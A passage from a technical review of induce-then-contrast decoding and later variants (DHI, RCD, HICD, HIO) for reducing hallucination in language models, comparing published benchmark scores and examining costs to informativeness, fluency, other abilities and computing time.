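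Newer and larger models needed less help from the contrast. The wrong opinion lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews by less than a percentage point. Invented details lowered it from 94.85% to 87.30%, and the contrast lowered it further to 85.60%. On Yelp, however, the contrast raised accuracy from 92.50% to 95.55%.

All the suggestions in these tests were false, so the tests leave out the cases where the method is most likely to do harm. If a user suggests the right answer, the version of the question meant to mislead the model makes that answer more likely, and the subtraction then penalises it.

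Suggesting a specific error seems to be a strong way to induce it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave in to users more often when the challenges included some that named a particular wrong answer. A model given a general instruction to lie has to choose the falsehood itself, and it may choose one that the main model would never have stated.

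### Prompts that evoke carelessness

A careless model would guess when it lacks an answer and repeat whatever sounds familiar, without trying to avoid the truth. In principle, this behavior better matches the errors that ICD is meant to remove. In the example of the myth that a model represents as true, a careless run would repeat the myth more confidently, and the subtraction would then lower the myth's score.

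Researchers have used roughly similar prompts for other purposes. *Instructive Decoding* (2023) tries to make models follow instructions better by contrasting a normal instruction with a damaged one, which might have words missing and shuffled, be replaced by random words, or be left out entirely. Damaged instructions would probably induce confusion about the task more than false beliefs about the world. *Steering at the Source* pairs prompts that begin "You are a Hallucination assistant" with prompts for a helpful assistant to find directions in the model's activations. The same pairs could supply *p* and *q* for a contrast. ICD's own prompt mixes untruthfulness and carelessness, since it tells the model to fabricate when it doesn't know the answer and also to be dishonest in general.

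No published work appears to have compared the two kinds of prompt on the same model, or to have subtracted a run with a dishonest prompt when decoding from a model released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have also subtracted runs with misleading instructions in models that describe images, where *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* found that contrastive decoding pushed some wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Better instruction-following might make newer language models lie more convincingly, but Long and colleagues found no simple trend to extrapolate from, since the 8B version of Llama 3.1 lied far more consistently than the 70B version.

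## Later ways to build the induced model

ICD's induced model learns from a fixed list of false answers, which two later papers treat as its main weakness. Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained on a few types of error tends to reproduce only those types. Sheng and colleagues say the errors in the training data are too easy to recognise, so the induced model misses falsehoods that are close to the truth. If they are right, decoding away from the induced model may remove one false answer but leave another as the most likely output.

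Four methods were designed to induce better errors. DHI changes the training loss, RCD perturbs the training questions, HICD disperses the model's attention, and Hallucination-Induced Optimization (HIO) trains on pairs of true and false image descriptions.

### DHI: training on true answers

DHI stands for Diverse Hallucination Induction. Its training data contains no falsehoods. Guo and colleagues took the correct answers from HaluEval's question-answering part and had GPT-4o expand each one into a full sentence. They recorded which tokens in the sentence make up the answer, and dropped unsuitable items such as "why" questions. This left 9,196 sentences. The loss is

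L = −Σ log P(token) + (1 − α) Σ log P(answer token)

where the first sum runs over all the tokens in the sentence and the second only over the answer tokens. The setting α lies between 0 and 1.

An answer token appears in both sums, so its total contribution is

−log P + (1 − α) log P = −α log P

This is the ordinary training loss multiplied by α. At α = 0.05, the setting that scored best on TruthfulQA, a correct answer token counts for a twentieth as much as any other token. The loss still falls when the correct token becomes more probable, so the formula doesn't push the model towards a wrong answer.

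The paper's text doesn't match its printed formula. According to the text, the correct tokens get a negative loss, α = 0 gives an ordinary language model, and higher values push the model further from the truth. In the formula, α = 1 gives ordinary training, and higher values teach the correct answer more strongly.

The code may have actually reversed the loss, for example by using +α log P for the answer tokens. Guo and colleagues' reason for expanding the answers into sentences suggests this: training collapsed when they marked every token in a short answer for avoidance. A reversed loss could cause that collapse, whereas multiplying the whole loss by a small positive number shouldn't. Because log P has no lower limit, the model can keep reducing a reversed loss by making the correct tokens less probable.

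A reversed loss would also explain why the errors might be more diverse. One training step on it lowers the correct token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model's most likely errors gain the most. The table shows one such step for the earlier Derrick Rose example, where the correct answer is "one", and a step of the same size that raises the false answer "two", as ICD's training would. Both steps act directly on the logits, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.05 of the main model's probability.

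| Token | p (main) | q after lowering "one" | Score p/q | q after raising "two" | Score p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| "one" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| "three" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.31 |

The correct answer scores highest with either method, but "three" scores closer to it when the training targets one particular falsehood. Training that lowers the probability of the correct token makes every false token more probable relative to it. But this only helps on new questions if the model learns to avoid correct answers in general, and it can only avoid what it represents as correct. If it represents a popular myth as correct, the subtraction would favour the myth, as it might with a model prompted to lie.

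DHI also changes the attention mask, the rule that determines which earlier tokens the model can use at each position. Normally the model can use all of them, but during training DHI blocks the tokens after the answer from using the answer tokens. In "Derrick Rose won the award one time in his career", the model would process "time in his career" without access to "one". This is meant to keep the penalty on the answer from disturbing the words that follow, so that the induced model remains fluent and differs from the main model mostly at the answer.

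With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the main model, DHI scored 41.9 in MC1, 72.6 in MC2 and 45.0 in MC3 on TruthfulQA. Guo and colleagues list ICD at 40.5, 69.7 and 41.3, lower on all three. But Zhang and colleagues had reported an MC1 of 46.32 for ICD, which is 4.4 points higher than DHI's, or about 36 questions. They also got an MC1 of 41.79 by subtracting the untouched base model, almost the same as DHI's, although DHI's MC2 and MC3 are more than 10 points higher.

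The results on biographies look better.

| Decoding | Share of people with a biography | Claims per biography | Precision | Supported claims per 100 people | Unsupported claims per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% | 1,090 | 620 |
| ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% | 1,115 | 570 |
| DHI | 41.2% | 49.9 | 68.1% | 1,400 | 660 |

By this rough count, DHI wrote about 28% more supported claims than greedy decoding and only about 6% more unsupported ones. It gave answers about more people and still had the highest precision. But the cause of this result is unclear. For biographies, the paper describes an induced model trained on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified, which is ICD's training method, not DHI's. A similar sentence about TruthfulQA mentions 10,000 false answers. The settings also differ from ICD's, with two passes through the data instead of 15,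 larger batches and a learning rate 20 times higher. The greedy and ICD rows match the original ICD paper exactly, so Guo and colleagues probably copied them. In that case, DHI may have been scored with a different version of the automatic checker.

### RCD: disturbing the questions

RCD keeps ICD's false answers but makes them harder to learn. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. During training, Sheng and colleagues shift the question's embeddings with the fast gradient method.

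At each step, the model first computes the probability of the false answer as usual. It then computes the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would raise the log-probability of that answer fastest. The method moves the embeddings the opposite way by a fixed distance ε:

r = −ε g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. With two numbers instead of thousands, a gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5. At ε = 0.1 the shift is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the log-probability of the false answer by about 0.5 and so cuts its probability by about 40%. The training loss is the average of the loss on the original question and the loss on the shifted one:

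L = ½ [L(x, y) + L(x + r, y)]

Here *x* is the question and *y* the false answer. The induced model therefore has to give the false answer even when the question has moved in the direction that most lowers that answer's probability. This roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

Sheng and colleagues call the shifted questions "hard negative samples" and argue that the model learns more diverse hallucinations from them. But *y* is the same in both terms, so RCD adds no new false answers and only trains the model to give the same ones over a wider range of inputs. This could well help the tendency to hallucinate carry over to new questions, but it isn't obvious that the errors would become more varied.

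The main model is again Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the induced model again starts from the base version.

| Test | Greedy | ICD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 37.62 | 46.32 | 50.06 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 54.60 | 69.08 | 74.35 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 28.12 | 41.25 | 47.98 |
| FACTOR, news | 65.05 | 65.05 | 65.44 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 56.96 | 57.66 | 59.17 |
| FACTOR, expert | 66.10 | 68.64 | 78.81 |
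| TriviaQA, exact match | 46.50 | 50.88 | 51.17 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 46.50 | 50.66 | 50.92 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 23.49 | 26.23 | 26.57 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 21.45 | 24.38 | 24.65 |

RCD has the highest score in every row, but it was also tried in the most configurations. For each benchmark, Sheng and colleagues trained induced models on four sets of data from HaluEval (questions, summaries, dialogue, and all three combined). For RCD they also tried three values of ε. They then reported the best result, out of 12 for RCD and four for ICD.

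On TruthfulQA, which method scores higher on MC1 depends on the training data. RCD scores 50.06 when trained on false summaries. When both methods train on false question-answer pairs, as in the original ICD experiment, RCD scores 43.08 and ICD scores 46.32, though RCD remains slightly ahead on MC2 and MC3.

RCD and ICD differ most on FACTOR's small expert subset, where RCD got 186 of the 236 items right (79%), ICD 162 (69%) and greedy decoding 156 (66%). RCD's lead depends on using question-answer data with ε = 1. With the same data and a smaller ε, it scored about 70% to 72%, and its best results with the other three data sets were between 66% and 70%, close to ICD's. On the news subset, RCD beat ICD by four items out of 1,036.

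These tests also provide new evidence about ICD. On FACTOR, ICD slightly lowered accuracy on all three subsets when the induced model was trained on question-answer pairs. But it beat greedy decoding with all four sets of data on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, by about 4 points and 2 to 3 points respectively. RCD added only about 0.3 points more. The model writes its own answers in both of these tests, so ICD helps with more than choosing between given answers.

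On Natural Questions, F1 is lower than exact match, which should never happen because an answer identical to the reference gets full credit under both. The "exact match" score here probably counts any answer that contains the reference answer. That would reward longer answers, but they can't be the whole explanation for the higher scores, because F1 penalises extra words and rises by about as much.

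Sheng and colleagues also subtracted the 7B induced model from larger Llama 2 chat models. RCD reached an MC1 of 53.49 with the 13B model and 54.71 with the 70B, compared with 48.47 and 51.04 for ICD. RCD's induced model had 30,000 training samples in this comparison. The ICD scores are identical to those in the original paper, whose induced model had 10,000. More data may not have helped ICD, though, since its MC1 with the 7B chat model fell to 41.73 when the induced model was trained on all three formats combined.

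### HICD: scattering attention

HICD alters some of the model's attention heads without changing its parameters. LLaMA-7B has about a thousand heads. At each position, a head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a mixture of the tokens' information in those proportions. A head that has learned to pick out the subject of a question might put most of its weight on "Derrick Rose". Jiang and colleagues choose 30 to 70 heads and make the weights within each one equal, so at the tenth token, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1. The altered heads still pass on information but no longer select what is relevant. The model's predictions with these heads become the *q* in the contrast.

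To choose the heads, they take questions with known right and wrong answers and measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output. If R is a head's importance for the right answers and W its average importance for the wrong ones, the score for choosing heads is

S = R − s(R − W) = (1 − s)R + sW

The stated aim is to pick heads that matter for right answers and avoid those that matter for wrong ones. But *s* is at least 1 in every listed setting. On TruthfulQA it is 10, which gives S = 10W − 9R, so the formula as printed favours heads that matter for wrong answers and penalises those that matter for right ones.

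There is a second oddity on TruthfulQA. HICD's score is (1 + a) log p − a log q. For most tests the best *a* was between 0.38 and 1.3, but for TruthfulQA Jiang and colleagues set it to −6. The score becomes

6 log q − 5 log p

This favours the altered model's predictions and subtracts the original model's. So HICD's TruthfulQA scores aren't evidence for decoding away from an untruthful model. If anything, they suggest that the altered model was the more truthful of the two on this test. The selection formula may explain this, since scattering the attention of heads that matter for wrong answers might make a model less likely to give those answers. But that wouldn't explain why positive values worked best on the other tests.

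Even with this setting, the results on TruthfulQA are mixed.

| Main model | MC1, greedy | MC1, HICD | MC2, greedy | MC2, HICD | MC3, greedy | MC3, HICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.62 | 25.45 | 41.21 | 53.71 | 19.33 | 26.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.51 | 23.99 | 43.30 | 51.28 | 22.40 | 25.89 |
| Qwen-7B | 30.59 | 25.94 | 46.95 | 47.30 | 25.06 | 27.29 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 49.71 | 49.75 | 63.23 | 65.63 | 37.15 | 37.92 |
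| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.31 | 40.21 | 56.91 | 59.79 | 30.43 | 34.45 |

MC1 fell by more than 4 points for two of the five models and rose by less than 2 for the others. On FACTOR, where *a* was positive, all five models gained between 0.3 and 3.6 points on the Wikipedia and news subsets.

HICD did better on tests of using a given text. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right continuation of a passage, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.2%. On NQ-Swap, where the supplied document contains an altered fact that the model is supposed to repeat, its score rose from 56.3% to 69.6%, slightly above the 68.2% of context-aware decoding. This pattern makes sense because scattering a model's attention mostly disrupts its use of the supplied text, so its errors are more likely to be misreadings than mistakes about the world. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations they induced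 were less useful for contrast on factual tests.

They also tried a shortened form of ICD's dishonest prompt with LLaMA-7B. The prompt raised MC1 from 23.6 to 28.0, more than HICD did, but it raised MC2 by only about 2 points, while HICD raised it by 12.5. They didn't compare HICD with a fine-tuned induced model.

Like RCD, HICD benefited from choices made on the test benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues selected the heads with questions from each benchmark and reported the best result from several runs. But selecting heads on the same benchmark seems to explain little of the gain. On TruthfulQA, the average of the three scores was 28.1 without HICD, 35.1 with heads chosen on TruthfulQA, and 34.9 with heads chosen on HellaSwag.

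### HIO: preferring the false description

HIO is for models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't there. Lyu and colleagues point out that earlier methods induced such errors by blurring or distorting the image, which gave no control over the kind of error produced. They instead train an "evil" model on pairs of descriptions that differ mainly where a person has corrected a mistake.

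The training method is a reversed form of direct preference optimisation. Normally, this technique takes a better and a worse answer and trains the model to favour the better one more than a frozen copy of the original model does. HIO swaps the two answers. For a false description *f* and a true one *t*, the loss is

L = −log σ( c [ log(q_f / p_f) − log(q_t / p_t) ] )

where *q* is the probability under the model in training, *p* the probability under the frozen copy, and *c* a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the expression in square brackets rises. That expression is positive when

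q_f / q_t > p_f / p_t

which is the condition for the true answer to overtake the false one at β = 1. Of the four methods, HIO is therefore the only one that directly trains for what the contrast requires. (Its contrast uses a = 1, or β = 2 in ICD's terms, which requires a larger difference when the main model prefers the false answer.)

Each pair of descriptions covers only one falsehood, so Lyu and colleagues generate more. They also take the main model's most probable tokens at the point where the two descriptions diverge, let the model complete a sentence from each, and treat the results as further false descriptions. These contain errors the main model is likely to make. The paper acknowledges that some of them will be correct, but the human correction supplies the right answer for comparison. The model can sometimes satisfy the preference loss without widening the gap between the logits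 of the false and true tokens at every step, so an extra term in the loss widens it.

The clearest results come from CHAIR, a test that compares the objects mentioned in a description with those in the image. On 500 images, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.4% to 10.5%. The descriptions also became longer and mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Contrasting with a distorted image instead reduced the two shares only to 48.6% and 14.9%.

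On POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the image, HIO raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3% to 90.2% with randomly chosen objects, and from 79.0% to 84.3% with objects chosen to be misleading. The baseline uses sampling, so greedy decoding might have closed part of the gap. But with MiniGPT-4 and misleading objects on another set of images, HIO lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 58.4%, while contrast with a distorted image raised it to 60.7%.

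A more recent result is reason for caution about this whole family of methods. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* found that contrast raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them, for every method and model tested. Replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size gave better CHAIR scores than the contrastive methods did. This criticism may apply less to HIO because its training targets specific false words, but Lyu and colleagues didn't compare it with noise.

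Another response to narrow errors is to subtract several induced models at once. *CRoPS* (2026), which also concerns models that describe images, proposes the score

(1 + a₁ + a₂ + …) log p − a₁ log q₁ − a₂ log q₂ − …

with one *q* and one *a* for each induced model. This equals log p plus a₁ log(p/q₁), a₂ log(p/q₂) and so on. An induced model that agrees with the main model on a token contributes nothing for that token, so each one can specialise in a different kind of error. But if one induced model gives a falsehood more probability than the main model does and another gives it less, their effects partly cancel. Specialists therefore have to stay close to the main model outside their speciality. Induced models that resemble each other mostly add computing time, as the paper points out.

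### How far the scores are comparable

The four methods need different things and probably induce different errors.

| Method | What it needs | Errors it probably induces |
|---|---|---|
| DHI | True sentences with the answer marked, and fine-tuning | Whatever the model finds most plausible after the right answer, if the loss is really reversed |
| RCD | False answers, and fine-tuning at about twice the cost per step | The same kinds as ICD, over a wider range of questions |
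| HICD | Questions with right and wrong answers to select heads, but no fine-tuning | Misreadings of the prompt or document |
| HIO | Pairs of true and corrected false descriptions, and 2 to 4 hours of training on several graphics processors | The invented objects that the main model is most likely to mention |

Only DHI and RCD can be compared directly with ICD on TruthfulQA, because HICD's scores come mostly from other main models and HIO works on images. But the published scores for ICD differ between papers. *Lower Layers Matter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a fourth set of ICD scores. Its own method keeps ICD's induced model but adds two differences to the contrast, one between the two models' predictions at a lower layer and one between their predictions when both are instructed to focus on factual words. All the scores below are for ICD with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

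| Source | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| Sheng and colleagues | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| Chen and colleagues | 45.09 | 69.10 | 41.59 |
| Guo and colleagues | 40.5 | 69.7 | 41.3 |

The exact agreement in the first two rows probably doesn't come from a successful replication. Sheng and colleagues state that they reran ICD, but their TruthfulQA scores for three formats of training data all match the original to two decimal places, which is very unlikely after retraining. Their scores on the other benchmarks have no counterpart in the original paper, so those must be their own. Guo and colleagues don't explain their low MC1 score. Their other baselines match the original paper after rounding.

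ICD's MC1 scores differ by up to 5.8 points between papers, or about 48 questions. Each later method's gain over the ICD score in its own paper is smaller than that: 1.4 points for DHI, 3.7 for RCD and 4.8 for the method of Chen and colleagues. So the MC1 scores don't establish that any of them is better than ICD. The evidence is stronger on MC2 and MC3, where the ICD scores differ by less than a point and the later methods lead by about 3 to 7 points. But a method can also raise MC2 by merely exaggerating existing preferences, and RCD may do this to some extent because it gives the induced model a weight of 1.6.

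Chen and colleagues also tested ICD on a newer main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), and raised its MC1 from 43.1 to 61.8. This gain is about twice the one with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which suggests that ICD doesn't depend on the weaknesses of one generation of models. Their own method raised the score further, to 64.5. The published results for DHI and RCD cover only Llama 2.

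## What is lost in informativeness, fluency, ability and computing time

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, and the open-ended version of TruthfulQA makes this easy. Yu and colleagues quote the standard prompt, which tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. That reply counts as true but uninformative.

### How contrast can produce refusals

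Contrasting a model with a smaller one can make it decline to answer more often. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-33B, refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7% of answers. The share of true answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the share of informative ones fell from 69.0% to 45.0%. They suspect refusals rose because the larger model follows instructions better, and the prompt instructs it to use the refusal phrase. The subtraction amplifies anything the larger model does more than the smaller one, including behavior unrelated to facts.

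DoLa had the opposite effect on the same model. It cut refusals to 8.2% and lowered the share of true answers to 56.4%, but raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%.

ICD might also increase refusals, because its induced model is trained on confident false answers. Building the induced model from the base model should increase them further, since the unmodified base model wrote a biography for everyone.

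### The open-ended results for ICD and RCD

Sheng and colleagues ran the open-ended test with three kinds of contrast. The first four columns of figures are their results, in percent, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Contrast with | True | Informative | Combined | Refused | True but uninformative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a smaller model | 70.21 | 42.25 | 19.23 | 29.98 | 50.98 | 23.02 |
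| ICD's induced model | 62.85 | 77.65 | 41.16 | 23.50 | 21.69 | 36.49 |
| RCD's induced model | 68.05 | 79.66 | 47.73 | 23.13 | 20.32 | 31.93 |

They describe the combined score as the harmonic mean of truth and informativeness, but a harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers, and these scores are lower than both. The scores also don't match the products of the two numbers, which would be 29.7, 48.8 and 54.2. They fit the share of answers that are both true and informative, which is how Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) label the same column in *DeCoRe*. The last two columns assume that reading.

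On this reading, about half of the answers from contrast with a smaller model were true only because they said nothing useful. Refusals made up 30% of answers, so another 21% must have been vague or evasive. This method had the highest truth score, but only 46% of its informative answers were true, compared with 53% for ICD and 60% for RCD. RCD's advantage over ICD doesn't come from saying less, because its answers were slightly more informative and it refused about as often.

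The table has no row for greedy decoding, so it doesn't show whether ICD made the model more or less informative. A baseline from another paper would be unreliable. Gema and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B with greedy decoding refused 43.9% of the questions, but *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports 13.5% for what is probably the same model, as both papers give an MC1 of 39.41.

Refusal rates also don't directly measure how much information is lost. Yu and colleagues noticed that, with their method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often follows "I have no comment" with a short reason for its uncertainty, and these answers get full marks for both truth and informativeness. In tests by Gema and colleagues, Llama 3 70B refused to answer 53% of the questions, but only 22% of its answers were rated uninformative, so at least 31% of its answers were refusals that the judge rated as informative.

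*Listen to the Layers* partly addresses this problem by also scoring the answers without the refusals. The share of true answers then falls from 66.0% to 60.7% without contrast and from 71.8% to 67.0% with DoLa, so DoLa still scores higher. If we assume that every refusal counted as true, the same correction to the table above gives 57% for contrast with a smaller model, 51% for ICD and 58% for RCD. Contrast with a smaller model still scores higher than ICD because its evasive answers other than refusals are still counted.

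Combined scores in other papers also need care. *Listen to the Layers* and *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. Chuang and colleagues seem to have used this product for contrast with a smaller model, and the percentage of answers that are both true and informative for the other rows of the same table. This affects their result for LLaMA-33B, where contrast with the smaller model appears to raise the combined score from 31.7 to 36.7. In the rows that use the second definition, almost every answer is true, informative or both. If the same holds for the contrast row, contrast lowered the percentage of answers that are both true and informative from 31.7% to about 27%.

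### Biographies and the judgment of GPT-4

ICD's gain on biographies could also come partly from the model declining to answer more often. It wrote 36.1% of the 500 biographies requested, compared with 37.5% without ICD, a difference of about seven biographies.

FActScore averages only over the biographies that the model writes, so dropping even seven poor ones can raise the score. If ICD had changed nothing else and every claim in those seven biographies was unsupported, the average would have risen from 63.8% to 66.3%, which is ICD's whole gain. If 16% of their claims were supported, as for the most obscure people in the tests by Min and colleagues, the average would have risen by 1.9 points. If they were typical biographies, it wouldn't have changed. These are extreme assumptions, and the corrected birth year of Vasily Chuikov shows that ICD does change individual facts. But the published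 averages can't separate the effect of such corrections from the effect of dropping biographies, which would require comparing only the people for whom both methods wrote one.

The comparison by GPT-4 covered fluency and relevance to the topic as well as factuality.

| Judgment on 80 biographies | ICD better | Tie | Greedy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 32 | 31 | 17 |
| Fluency | 17 | 48 | 15 |
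| Relevance to the topic | 16 | 50 | 14 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ICD maintains fluency and relevance, but their test used 80 biographies and could only have detected a large loss. A 95% confidence interval for fluency runs from a net loss in about 11% of biographies to a net gain in about 16%.

The paper also doesn't explain where the ties came from, although its published instructions let GPT-4 choose only one biography or the other. GPT-4 may have judged each pair in both orders, with a tie recorded when the verdicts disagreed.

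### Damage to grammar and obvious answers

A strong contrast can damage grammar, including subject–verb agreement, which Li and colleagues point out even small models have learned. Suppose the text so far is "The members of the team", and both models give "were" a probability of 0.5. The main model gives "was" 0.01 and the induced model gives it 0.005. At β = 1, "were" scores 1 and "was" scores 2, so the ungrammatical word wins unless the plausibility filter removes it. At β = 2, "were" scores 0.5 and "was" scores 0.02, so the grammatical word wins.

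*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that it calls "obvious blindness". In its example, the clues in a question point to "Bees". Both the large and the small model give this answer the highest probability, but only the large one also gives some probability to "Invertebrates". The subtraction then favours "Invertebrates", which is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

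In an invented example, the large model gives "Bees" a probability of 0.60 and "Invertebrates" 0.10, while the small model gives them 0.50 and 0.01. "Invertebrates" scores higher than "Bees", with 10 against 1.2 at β = 1 and 1.0 against 0.72 at β = 2. A filter of 0.1 doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because the threshold is only 0.06. A stricter filter would, but Chang and colleagues point out that filtering out too many tokens makes the output less varied.

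Their explanation is that contrast extrapolates. The form of the score with contrast strength *a* can be rewritten as

log p + a (log p − log q)

so it starts from the main model's prediction and moves away from the subtracted model's by *a* times the gap between them. Chang and colleagues prove that if each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the result ranks tokens as a much larger model would. At β = 2, where *a* is 1, subtracting a 7B model from a 70B one would imitate a model with 700 billion parameters. As β approaches 1, the imagined size grows without limit.

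Linear extrapolation eventually stops matching real predictions. "Bees" already has a high probability in both models and can't rise much further, while the extrapolated score of "Invertebrates" keeps climbing. ICD's two models are usually the same size, so it extrapolates the differences made by fine-tuning instead. The same problem could still occur wherever fine-tuning leaves the probability of an obviously true answer unchanged but makes a less suitable answer much less likely.

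Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a penalty on repeated tokens. In detoxification, subtracting a toxic model can also make the text less fluent.

### Effects on other abilities

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ICD harms Llama-2-7B-Chat on general benchmarks, and Sheng and colleagues later repeated two of the tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and ARC has science questions. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4-turbo prefers a model's answers to its own.

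| Test | Reported in | No contrast | ICD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ICD paper | 46.35 | 46.02 | not tested |
| MMLU | RCD paper | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| ARC | ICD paper | 66.41 | 67.29 | not tested |
| ARC-Challenge | RCD paper | 54.8 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | ICD paper | 4.91 | 5.17 | not tested |

ICD lowered MMLU scores by at most half a point in both papers, but its effect on ARC differed. It raised the score by 0.9 points in the ICD paper and lowered it by 5.0 in the RCD paper. The two papers' ARC scores without contrast are nearly 12 points apart, so they evidently used different questions or scoring. The ICD paper may have used all of ARC rather than only ARC-Challenge, the harder part.

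A drop of five points on ARC-Challenge is about 59 of its 1,172 test questions, which is probably too many to be chance. But neither paper reports the contrast strength, the filter or the induced model's training data for these tests. At β = 1 without a filter, ICD can overturn correct answers that the main model is confident in, whereas β = 2 with a filter of 0.1 leaves most of them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' claim that ICD doesn't hurt the model's original abilities may therefore hold only for some settings.

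The AlpacaEval result is reassuring about general writing, but it rules out only a large change. The gain of 0.26 points is equivalent to about two of the 805 instructions. Neither paper tested step-by-step mathematics. In experiments by Chuang and colleagues, contrasting the 13B, 33B and 65B LLaMA models with LLaMA-7B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 5 to 8 points. They suggest that the 7B model has some reasoning ability, which the contrast penalises. ICD's induced model should retain most of the main model's reasoning ability, so ICD might cause the same problem at high contrast strength.

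The loss on common-sense questions is similar but smaller. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), contrast with a smaller model lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by between 0.4 and 3.6 points for all four sizes of LLaMA. The loss disappeared for the 65B model when its final answer was chosen by majority vote over 20 answers.

Gema and colleagues' results suggest that a higher TruthfulQA score can accompany worse factual recall. They subtracted three different models from Llama 3 70B: the ordinary 8B model, the 70B model with its retrieval heads masked, and a smaller model with its retrieval heads masked. Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy information from earlier text. PopQA contains questions about less well-known subjects, and IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a minimum length.

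| Test | No contrast | Minus ordinary 8B | Minus masked 70B | Minus masked smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 49.57 | 57.77 | 53.98 | 55.32 |
| TriviaQA | 74.77 | 72.83 | 74.76 | 73.87 |
| PopQA | 40.63 | 37.03 | 40.58 | 39.09 |
| Natural Questions | 40.08 | 36.23 | 40.45 | 39.21 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 77.45 | 71.72 | 78.56 | 61.37 |

Subtracting the ordinary 8B model gave the largest gain on TruthfulQA and the largest losses on all three tests of recall. Subtracting a masked copy of the main model did almost no harm, but subtracting the smaller masked model lowered the score for following instructions by 16 points. This supports the argument that the subtracted model should resemble the main one. It also suggests that using a small induced model to save computing time, as Zhang and colleagues did with a 1.3B one, may harm other abilities. They didn't report general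 benchmarks for that version. However, Sheng and colleagues found that ICD improved recall on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when the induced model was the same size as the main one.

### Computing time and memory

Each token requires a pass through both models, so ICD roughly doubles the computation when they are the same size. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues say that latency, the time a user waits, increases by about 1.6 times. They repeat this in the limitations of the published version, but say in its main text that ICD doesn't reduce speed at all because the two models can run simultaneously.

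Both statements could be true on different hardware. With a separate processor for each model, the wait is only slightly longer than for the slower of the two, but the second processor isn't free. With one processor, the passes compete for the same resources. Sheng and colleagues used a single A100, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and measured these times:

| Decoding | Seconds | Relative to greedy |
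|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 7B | 138.4 | 1.00 |
| Contrast of 13B with 7B | 357.6 | 2.58 |
| ICD | 402.4 | 2.91 |
| RCD | 384.7 | 2.78 |

Two passes through 7B models should take about twice as long as one, so nearly a third of ICD's time was probably overhead, such as unoptimised code or longer answers. Sheng and colleagues present RCD as slightly faster than ICD, but after training the two methods do the same computation for each token, so the 4% difference more likely reflects noise or answer length.

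In other measurements, the slowdown is closer to twofold. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), a model that describes images normally took 29.7 milliseconds per token, and about 56 with either of two methods that need a second pass. DoLa, which reuses a single pass, took 33.7 milliseconds in the same study, and added only 1% to 8% to decoding time in tests by Chuang and colleagues.

In ICD's main experiment, the chat model and the induced model can't share weights, so a user has to hold two full sets in memory, about 14 gigabytes each at the usual 16 bits per weight. Each model also needs memory for its own record of the text so far.

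If the two models share weights, one processor can run both in a single batch. Generating text for one user mostly involves reading weights from memory, so a second sequence adds little time while the processor has spare capacity. On a busy server, the second sequence uses capacity that could have gone to another user.

A smaller induced model adds less computation. The 1.3B induced model adds about a fifth to the computation of a 7B main model, and a 7B induced model adds about a tenth to that of a 70B main model.

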